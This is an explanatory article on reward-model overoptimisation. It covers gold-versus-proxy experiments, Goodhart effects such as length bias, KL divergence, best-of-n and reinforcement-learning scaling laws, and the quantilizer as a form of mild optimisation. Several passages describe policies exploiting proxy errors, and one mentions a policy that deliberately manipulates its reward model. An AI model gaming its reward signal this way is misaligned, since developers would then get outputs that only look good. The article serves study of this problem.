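# Gold and proxy reward models as a test of mild optimisation

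## Reward models, imperfect proxies and the quantilizer

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers of language models use reward models in place of human judges because people cannot score millions of responses. The estimate contains errors, and a system that searches hard for high-scoring responses tends to find ones that the reward model overrates. Gold-versus-proxy experiments measure how much damage this does. Researchers pick one reward model, the gold reward model, and treat its scores as what people truly want. They train a second one, the proxy reward model, on labels from the first. Then they optimise a language model's responses for high proxy scores and record how the gold score changes. The results are relevant to the quantilizer, an older rule proposed in AI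 safety research for limiting how hard a system selects for a score that may be wrong.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

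The language model from the first step is the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions. Here an action is a whole response, and the base policy assigns a probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either one a mark, so the training data usually consist of pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked for the better one. They gathered 64,832 such comparisons. For the reward model they took a language model already trained on the task and added a final layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

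$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the labellers made. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is a convention, and a reward of 2 can't be interpreted without knowing what scores 0.

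A reward model never fits human judgements perfectly, partly because people disagree. On summaries of news articles, the largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested this way agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, leaving the language model unchanged. The method is crude but strong. OpenAI found that best-of-64 beat its reinforcement-learning model on WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, though the 64 attempts also visited many more websites.

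Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. After enough cycles, the policy may routinely generate responses that the base policy would almost never produce.

### Goodhart's law

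Both methods treat the reward model's score as the goal. This risks the problem described by Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Length is the best-known case in language models. Longer answers are often more complete, so length and quality are correlated among ordinary responses, and reward models learn the correlation. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with PPO on WebGPT's human comparisons, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length alone, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained when length was held roughly constant in this way. That figure is rough, because few answers from before and after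 training had similar lengths, and 15% remained for a more gently trained version. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, more than half of the gain remained.

They then replaced the reward model with a reward for closeness to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting model had a win rate of 56% against the base policy, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. Other language models judged the answers, and they may also favour long ones, so some of the measured improvement could reflect a bias they share with the reward model.

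Stiennon and colleagues had shown the bias more directly. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Developers have since tried to train the bias out, with mixed success. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, padding correct answers to more than twice their length without changing the result. All five had a length-related bias. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, penalising long answers enough that a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. A reward model with one known error corrected is still an imperfect proxy, and stronger selection will favour answers that benefit from whatever error remains.

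### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To say that selection is "harder" one needs a measure of it. The simplest looks at one response at a time. The density ratio is the number of times more likely a response has become under the optimised policy $\pi$ than it was under the base policy:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 50 means that the response turns up fifty times as often. KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) condenses all these ratios into one number, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the responses that the optimised policy produces:

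$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log w(y)\right]$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy samples only from a set of responses that had a total probability of 0.1 under the base policy, and keeps their relative frequencies the same. Each response becomes ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. With best-of-n sampling, the divergence grows slowly as n increases. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000.

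Developers also use the density ratio to limit how far a policy drifts from where it started. In reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of $\log w(y)$ from the reward of each response. Averaged over responses, this penalty is proportional to the KL divergence.

KL divergence is an average, though, so it can be small even when a policy makes one rare and harmful response far more likely. For example, if a policy gives a response with a base probability of one in a million 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves just like the base policy, the density ratio of that response is 10,000. The KL divergence of the whole policy is only about 0.08 nats, which is tiny by the standards of RLHF. A quantilizer rules out such a large increase by capping the density ratio.

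### Mild optimisation and the quantilizer

Mild optimisation means pursuing an objective only to a limited degree, so that errors in the objective do limited harm. *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the idea with a system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, while a maximiser keeps looking for ways to raise the probability that the car is pink from 0.999 to 0.9999, whatever that takes.

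The obvious remedy is to accept any plan that clears a set threshold, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This allows mild plans but does not rule out extreme ones. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that if a capable system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible, which also clears the threshold.

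Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 and presented it in a workshop paper the following year. The rule needs a base distribution of ordinary actions, a score and a fraction q. For a language model the base distribution is the base policy and the score is the proxy score. Rank the base policy's responses by proxy score, keep the top fraction q of the probability, discard the rest, and sample from what remains in the original proportions:

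$$\pi_q(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y \mid x)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(A response that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over.) A 0.1-quantilizer returns a random response from the best tenth, whereas best-of-n returns the best of its draws. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes the rule as a path between imitation and maximisation. At q = 1 the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser, confined to responses that the base policy could have produced.

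The safety argument takes two lines. By construction no response has a density ratio above 1/q. Now let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative, including costs that the designers have not thought of and the proxy score ignores. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_y \pi_q(y \mid x)\, c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{q}\, c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it was under the base policy. To apply this to a disaster, set the cost at 1 for a disastrous response and 0 for every other. If the base policy produces a disaster once in a million responses, a 0.1-quantilizer produces one at most once in 100,000. This holds even if the proxy gives the disaster the highest score of all, in which case a maximiser would choose it every time. Taylor also proved that, among rules which keep to such a limit on cost, none achieves a higher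 expected score.

The proof is attractive because it assumes nothing about the quality of the proxy, but it does assume a good deal about the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer can make a bad outcome up to ten times as likely as it is under the base policy, which is usually tolerable if the original risk is negligible but not if it is 5%. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider the main difficulty to be finding a distribution that is safe to sample from at random and whose top 1% will still probably get the task done. The bound also covers only one choice at a time. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes two choices in a row, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely, and MIRI acknowledged when announcing the paper that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

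There is a further gap, and it is the one that experiments might fill. The bound limits harm, but it gives no assurance that the top tenth by proxy score is any better than the average response. A small numerical case in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this easy to see. A base policy has three possible responses. Two are ordinary, each with probability 0.49 and with true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a rare "hack" with probability 0.02 and a true value of 0.4. The proxy gets the two ordinary responses in the right order but scores the hack above both. Applying different rules to these numbers gives the following:

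| Rule | Probability of the hack | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy (q = 1) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.40 |

The hack becomes exactly ten times as likely under the 0.1-quantilizer, so the bound is tight. But the milder 0.5-quantilizer is the best of these rules, and a designer could not have inferred that from the bound. Which rule is best depends on how true value changes along the proxy's ranking, and a designer would have to measure that for a real reward model.

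### Why the experiments use a gold model

Overoptimisation can in principle be measured with people. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising policies against one reward model, allowing each to drift further from the starting policy than the last, and had labellers compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The synthetic experiments were designed to reproduce this overoptimisation under controlled conditions.

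This evidence also takes a lot of human labour to collect. The training comparisons alone had taken thousands of hours of labellers' time, and a curve needs new judgements at every strength of optimisation. Neighbouring points often differ only slightly, and distinguishing a win rate of 52% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 comparisons. A curve with a dozen points therefore needs about 30,000, and a study of how the curve changes with the size of the reward model needs another 30,000 or so for each size.

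In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model because human labels are expensive. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and had been trained by OpenAI on human comparisons. They treated its scores as the true ones, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Each proxy learns from a limited sample of the gold model's judgements, just as an ordinary reward model learns from a limited sample of human judgements. But here the experimenters can find the true score of any response, at any strength of optimisation, by running the gold model.

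Researchers still use this design, with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and their largest training set had 300,000 comparisons, more than four times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had collected from people.

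## Best-of-n experiments: how the gold score rises and falls

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest form of optimisation to study with a gold model, because the language model never changes. Researchers can draw one large pool of responses to a prompt, score each response with both reward models, and work out which one best-of-n would have chosen for any smaller n. Gao and colleagues tested values of n up to 60,000, which was high enough to show the gold score rising to a peak and then falling.

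### Setting up the experiment

The experiment reused the setting of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions, so the prompts covered many kinds of task. For most runs, the base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had first learned from demonstrations written by people. The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model.

Gao and colleagues labelled each pair of responses by scoring both with the gold model and recording the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs and kept another 10,000 for testing. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than guessing, so the researchers dropped them.

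The labels were deterministic, so the response with the higher gold score always won, however narrow its lead. Human labellers are less consistent. The researchers tried imitating them by using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn gold scores into label probabilities, so that a narrow lead would often produce the "wrong" label, but the results were noisier. With deterministic labels, a proxy's errors come from its limited size and data, not from contradictory training examples.

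Because the labels are deterministic, a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 3, so the labels don't record how large the gold model's lead was. The researchers corrected for this afterwards by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring its implied probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, which makes a gold gain of 1 equal to one standard deviation. These adjustments don't change how a proxy ranks responses, so best-of-n still picks the same one.

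### Estimating the gold score at every n

To measure best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used an estimator that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described in *WebGPT* (2021). It makes much better use of samples than the simplest method, which for best-of-1,000 is to draw 1,000 responses, record the winner's gold score, and repeat. That method yields only one number per 1,000 responses.

Draw N responses to a prompt and sort them by proxy score, from worst to best. Now consider every possible subset of n responses. The response in position i wins a subset when it is a member and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 positions below it. Counting those subsets gives each response its weight:

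$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gold score of the response in position i. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true best-of-n gold score. The same pool can be used for every n up to N.

An example with four responses shows how the calculation works. Suppose their gold scores, listed from lowest to highest proxy score, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, so the response ranked first by proxy score is worse than two of the others. For n = 2 there are six subsets. The first-ranked response is selected in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so the average gold score is (3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5)/6 = 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.50 for n = 1, 0.53 for n = 3 and 0.40 for n = 4. As n increases, the average gold score rises and then falls, although the average proxy score of the selected response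 can only rise.

The estimate gets less reliable as n approaches N because it depends on fewer responses. At n = N, it is the gold score of a single response per prompt. The right-hand end of a best-of-n curve, where any decline would appear, is therefore the noisiest part, so researchers have to average over many prompts.

Nakano and colleagues used the estimator to predict how much people would like WebGPT's best-of-n answers. In place of a gold model, they scored the winning answers with a second reward model trained on separate human comparisons. The predictions were good up to n = 64. They expected the predictions to become too optimistic at larger n, because selecting answers with one reward model would eventually exploit the other too.

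### How far best-of-n moves the policy

To put best-of-n on the same scale as other methods, researchers convert n into a KL divergence. The usual formula, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy can be derived from a response's proxy rank u, its position from 0 to 1 when the base policy's responses are ordered by proxy score. Under the base policy every rank is equally likely, so the density of u is 1. The winner of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $n u^{n-1}$. This is also the ratio of the two densities, since the base policy's density is 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winners, which is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. For the best of n draws, $\mathbb{E}[\log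 u] = -1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

Best-of-10 corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.4 nats, best-of-100 to 3.6 and best-of-1,000 to 5.9. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats, so extending a best-of-n curve soon requires a very large number of samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for several years, is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes a continuous range of ranks, with no two draws alike, but a language model can give the same answer twice. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, so its true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

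The formula is accurate when samples are unlikely to repeat, as with long open-ended responses, but it overestimates the divergence when the winning answer was already probable. With the prompt "What is the capital of France?" the overestimate is considerable by about n = 20. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n achieves its score at a divergence no greater than the one shown in published curves. The correction matters when comparing best-of-n with another method at equal KL, but it does not affect findings about how the gold score changes with n.

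### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n a formula with two coefficients fitted the results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the base policy. When d is small the first coefficient dominates and the gold score rises by about α for each unit of d. The penalty $\beta d^2$ grows faster and eventually wins. To find the peak, set the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero:

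$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.)

Take α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen here for easy arithmetic. The peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400, and the gold gain there is 1.25 standard deviations. The rest of the curve looks like this:

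| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Best-of-10 achieves 72% of the greatest possible gain, and best-of-100 achieves 94%. The peak is also very flat. Going from 1,400 to 60,000 samples takes more than forty times as much compute and loses only 7% of the gain. In the formula, the gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which here means 25 nats and about 200 billion samples. Under a curve like this, mild selection is attractive mainly because it takes little compute and gives up little of the gain. Best-of-n at any practical n would still be far better than no selection.

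The peak's position is sensitive to the coefficients. If β were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from 6.25 to 11.1 nats, or from 1,400 samples to about 180,000. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore delay the decline until well past the number of samples a normal experiment would use.

### Predicting the curve in advance

Because a formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves after the fact, Gao and colleagues tested this one on data they had not yet collected. They chose it using results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The gold scores followed the prediction closely. The extrapolation in d was only from 2.4 to 3.2, which is smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, but this is still a stronger test than most published curve fits have had. The same formula did not work well for the proxy scores, which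 rose almost linearly with d but curved too much for a straight line to predict them.

The regularity is a property of averages. The researchers show what a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single sample was a ramble about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", the right answer, at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had nearly four times the sponge's proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 the winner was a definition of a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold score for this one prompt goes up, down and up again. (The last step is also a reminder that the gold model makes mistakes of its own.)

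### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell as that number grew. We can therefore estimate the best achievable gold score for a proxy of a size that nobody has trained, at least within the range tested.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained very little. To check whether the small datasets gave the network too few training steps, the researchers trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over. This barely lowered the loss on held-out comparisons, from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing would score 0.693. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold score after optimisation.

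Gao and colleagues found that α and β did not follow as clean a trend with the amount of data as they did with proxy size. They also suspected that two proxies with equal held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how each had reached that loss, but found only weak evidence for this.

The experiments compared only two sizes of base policy, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, although a more capable model might have been expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner.

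### Why the gold score falls

To explain the two coefficients, Gao and colleagues used David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart's law into four kinds of effect.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus an independent error Z, where both follow a normal distribution and average zero. Then the expected gold score of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

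$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error varies as much as the gold score does, half of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in the gold score and the other half is error. This fraction stays the same however strong the selection is, so the gold score keeps rising, at half the rate of the proxy score, and this kind of error cannot make it fall.

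*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy fails outside the conditions it was trained under. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may score very long answers highly even when the extra length no longer helps.

In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Length can be such a feature, since padding an answer does not make it more informative. The researchers expected causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their data. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. This requires a more capable policy than any they used, and they warned that their formulas may fail once it occurs.

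They reasoned that, because proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, the amount by which α falls short of the proxy's slope would measure selection for noise. They attributed β, and therefore the decline in the gold score, mostly to extremal failures. This fits the finding that β is smaller for larger proxies, which are presumably more robust.

Best-of-n can select responses from a region unfamiliar to the proxy, even though the base policy wrote all of them. A training set of 90,000 pairs contains 180,000 responses, and only about 18 of those would be in the top ten-thousandth by proxy rank. The proxy has therefore learned almost nothing about this region, which is where best-of-10,000 usually picks from. A quantilizer with a very small q would draw from the same region.

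This interpretation is plausible but untested. The noise result depends on the shape of the distributions, and the researchers acknowledge that a different kind of noise could also produce a decline. Comparing α with the proxy's slope is also awkward because a straight line did not fit the proxy scores well. The experiment establishes the shape of the curve, which several mechanisms could produce.

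### Results with other models and with people

Human judgements provide some direct evidence that quality declines under best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries from as many as 2,048 samples, using either their learned reward models or ROUGE, which counts overlapping words between a summary and a reference. People then judged the selected summaries. Those chosen by ROUGE were much worse, and their quality began to fall at a far smaller n than with the reward models. The formula would also lead us to expect an earlier peak with a cruder proxy.

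Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-versus-proxy experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and they went up to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats. Reaching that n for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. They reproduced the original results qualitatively. They also trained proxies on data with 25% of the labels flipped, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. When they selected by the average score of five proxies, the gold score declined with the noisy labels but not with the clean ones. So whether the gold score falls at practical values of n depends partly on how good the proxy is.

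Recent work at smaller n supports this. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score, with proxies and policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from three model families. They measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

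A share of 0 means the whole gain was real, and a share above 1 means the gold score ended below its starting point. For best-of-64, the average share was 0.42 when the proxies were trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. The three policy families had similar averages at each training-set size. Selecting from 64 samples still produced real gains with the weakest of these proxies, and more than four-fifths of the apparent gain was real with the best ones.

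### How the peak grows with the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues looked for the law that had eluded the original study, relating the best achievable gold score to the number of comparisons M. They propose that the gold gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. When K is the smaller quantity, the gain rises with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the early part of the curve above. When log M is smaller, the data are the limit and further selection brings nothing.

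The law comes from a simplified model. Imagine a large collection of possible responses whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs. Then no policy, however it uses the comparisons, can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

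The proof treats the two limits separately. For the limit from K, the base policy picks responses without any information about their gold scores, so the score of its pick is a draw from the normal distribution. By a standard inequality, moving this distribution by K nats raises the average score by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive t. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

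The data limits the policy's gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best the policy finds the highest of about 2pM draws, and the highest of k draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ above the mean. This limit grows so slowly that if the comparisons cover 1,000 suitable responses, doubling it would take $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, suitable responses.

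Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can nearly reach the bound. Comparing every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses gives the full ranking of the set, and picking the highest-ranked suitable response comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the bound when K and the number of suitable responses are large.

They trained proxies of three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the n that gave the highest average gold score for each proxy, and plotted the peak gain against M. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies and deterministic labels, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain among ten training-set sizes. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%.

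This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, roughly logarithmically, but much weaker evidence for the square root. A plain logarithm, $a + b\log M$, explained 99.0%, and a paired test showed no significant difference between it and the square-root form (p = 1.000 after correction for multiple comparisons). When labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula, which made about a third of them differ from the deterministic ones, the plain logarithm fitted slightly better, 95.4% against 95.1%. The square-root form fitted significantly better only for the two larger proxies with deterministic labels, and then only by a small margin.

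The two forms are hard to tell apart because their curves are almost the same over this range. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is about 13,400. By that point, 50% of the total improvement has occurred if the gold score follows a plain logarithm, and 54% if it follows the square root of the logarithm. With a and b free to adjust, noise can easily hide a difference of four percentage points. Separating the forms properly would require a far wider range of M.

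Two features of the design make the low end of the curve harder to interpret. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the training sets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, and the number of prompts may matter more than the number of comparisons. Training also made a single pass through the data in batches of 600, so the smallest set produced only one update of the network.

The theory also fits the experiment less well than the curve suggests. No response in the experiment appeared in more than one pair. If scores were independent, as in the simplified model, such data could show only which member of each pair was better, and the gain could never exceed 0.56σ, however many pairs there were. Real reward models do better because they learn features that carry over from one response to another, which the simplified model represents only through the fraction p. The gold scores were also not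 quite normally distributed. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the distributions were skewed towards low scores. The bound is a helpful analogy for why data should have diminishing returns, but the measured curve does not confirm the bound's assumptions.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with an idealised version of reinforcement learning called exponential tilting. It gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat{r}}$, where $\hat{r}$ is the response's proxy score, so a larger λ favours high-scoring responses more strongly. These weights are the exact optimum for a policy that maximises proxy score minus a KL penalty and can choose only among those responses. The fits were almost identical, with 99.1% of the variation explained for the smallest proxy, so the result does not depend on the particular weights that best-of-n assigns. These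 runs did not train a language model, so they don't test what happens when reinforcement learning finds responses outside the pool.

The proposed law also has no declining part. In the simplified model, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons, so choosing a response with a higher estimate can never lower the expected gold score. The gain levels off once the information in the comparisons is used up, and it does not fall afterwards. A trained proxy is not an ideal estimate, and its errors in the top ranks, where data are sparse, can make the gold score fall. The researchers recommend increasing the strength of selection by letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1, this means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The constant of proportionality depends on p, which a developer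 would have to estimate from measurements like these.

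## Reinforcement learning experiments compared with best-of-n

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning can move beyond the responses the base policy would plausibly write. Gao and colleagues ran PPO against the same proxies, with the same gold model, and again saw the gold score rise and then fall, but the curve had a different shape and covered a much wider range of KL divergence.

### The scaling law for reinforcement learning

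With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold scores:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients are not the same numbers as for best-of-n. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The peak is therefore at

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

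If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gain of 0.90 standard deviations. If β drops to 0.15, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gain rises to 1.55. In the experiments, β shrank as the proxy got larger, while α changed so little that one value worked for every proxy size.

The decline is gentler than for best-of-n, relative to the position of the peak. At twice the peak's value of d, the best-of-n formula gives no gain, while the reinforcement learning formula still gives 61% of its peak gain.

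The formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. If gold scores are normally distributed, no policy can gain more than $\sqrt{2}\,d$ standard deviations, by the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' bound. With the coefficients above, the formula exceeds that limit when d is below about 0.01, and it may be inaccurate well above that value. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, which needed an extra coefficient and fitted best when the exponent was small, making it nearly the same as the logarithm. The formula is therefore least reliable at small d, which limits its use for studying mild optimisation.

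The evidence is also weaker for the logarithm than for the best-of-n formula. The researchers fitted the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but the best-of-n formula was the only one they chose before collecting the data that tested it.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall without an explicit reward model. They used direct preference optimisation and two related methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. Under loose KL constraints, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The logarithmic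 law fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d had about the same error, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

Reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also starts to decline at a much higher divergence. Under best-of-n, a response's density ratio relative to the base policy depends only on its proxy rank, so all of the divergence contributes to a higher proxy score. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, and changes accumulate whether or not they affect the proxy score. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

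Suppose the base policy opens one response in 1,000 with a particular phrase, and training happens to make the policy open every response that way. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than that of best-of-1,000, yet neither the proxy score nor the gold score need change. Small changes also add up over a long response, because its KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average shift of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens gives 10 nats, as much as best-of-60,000.

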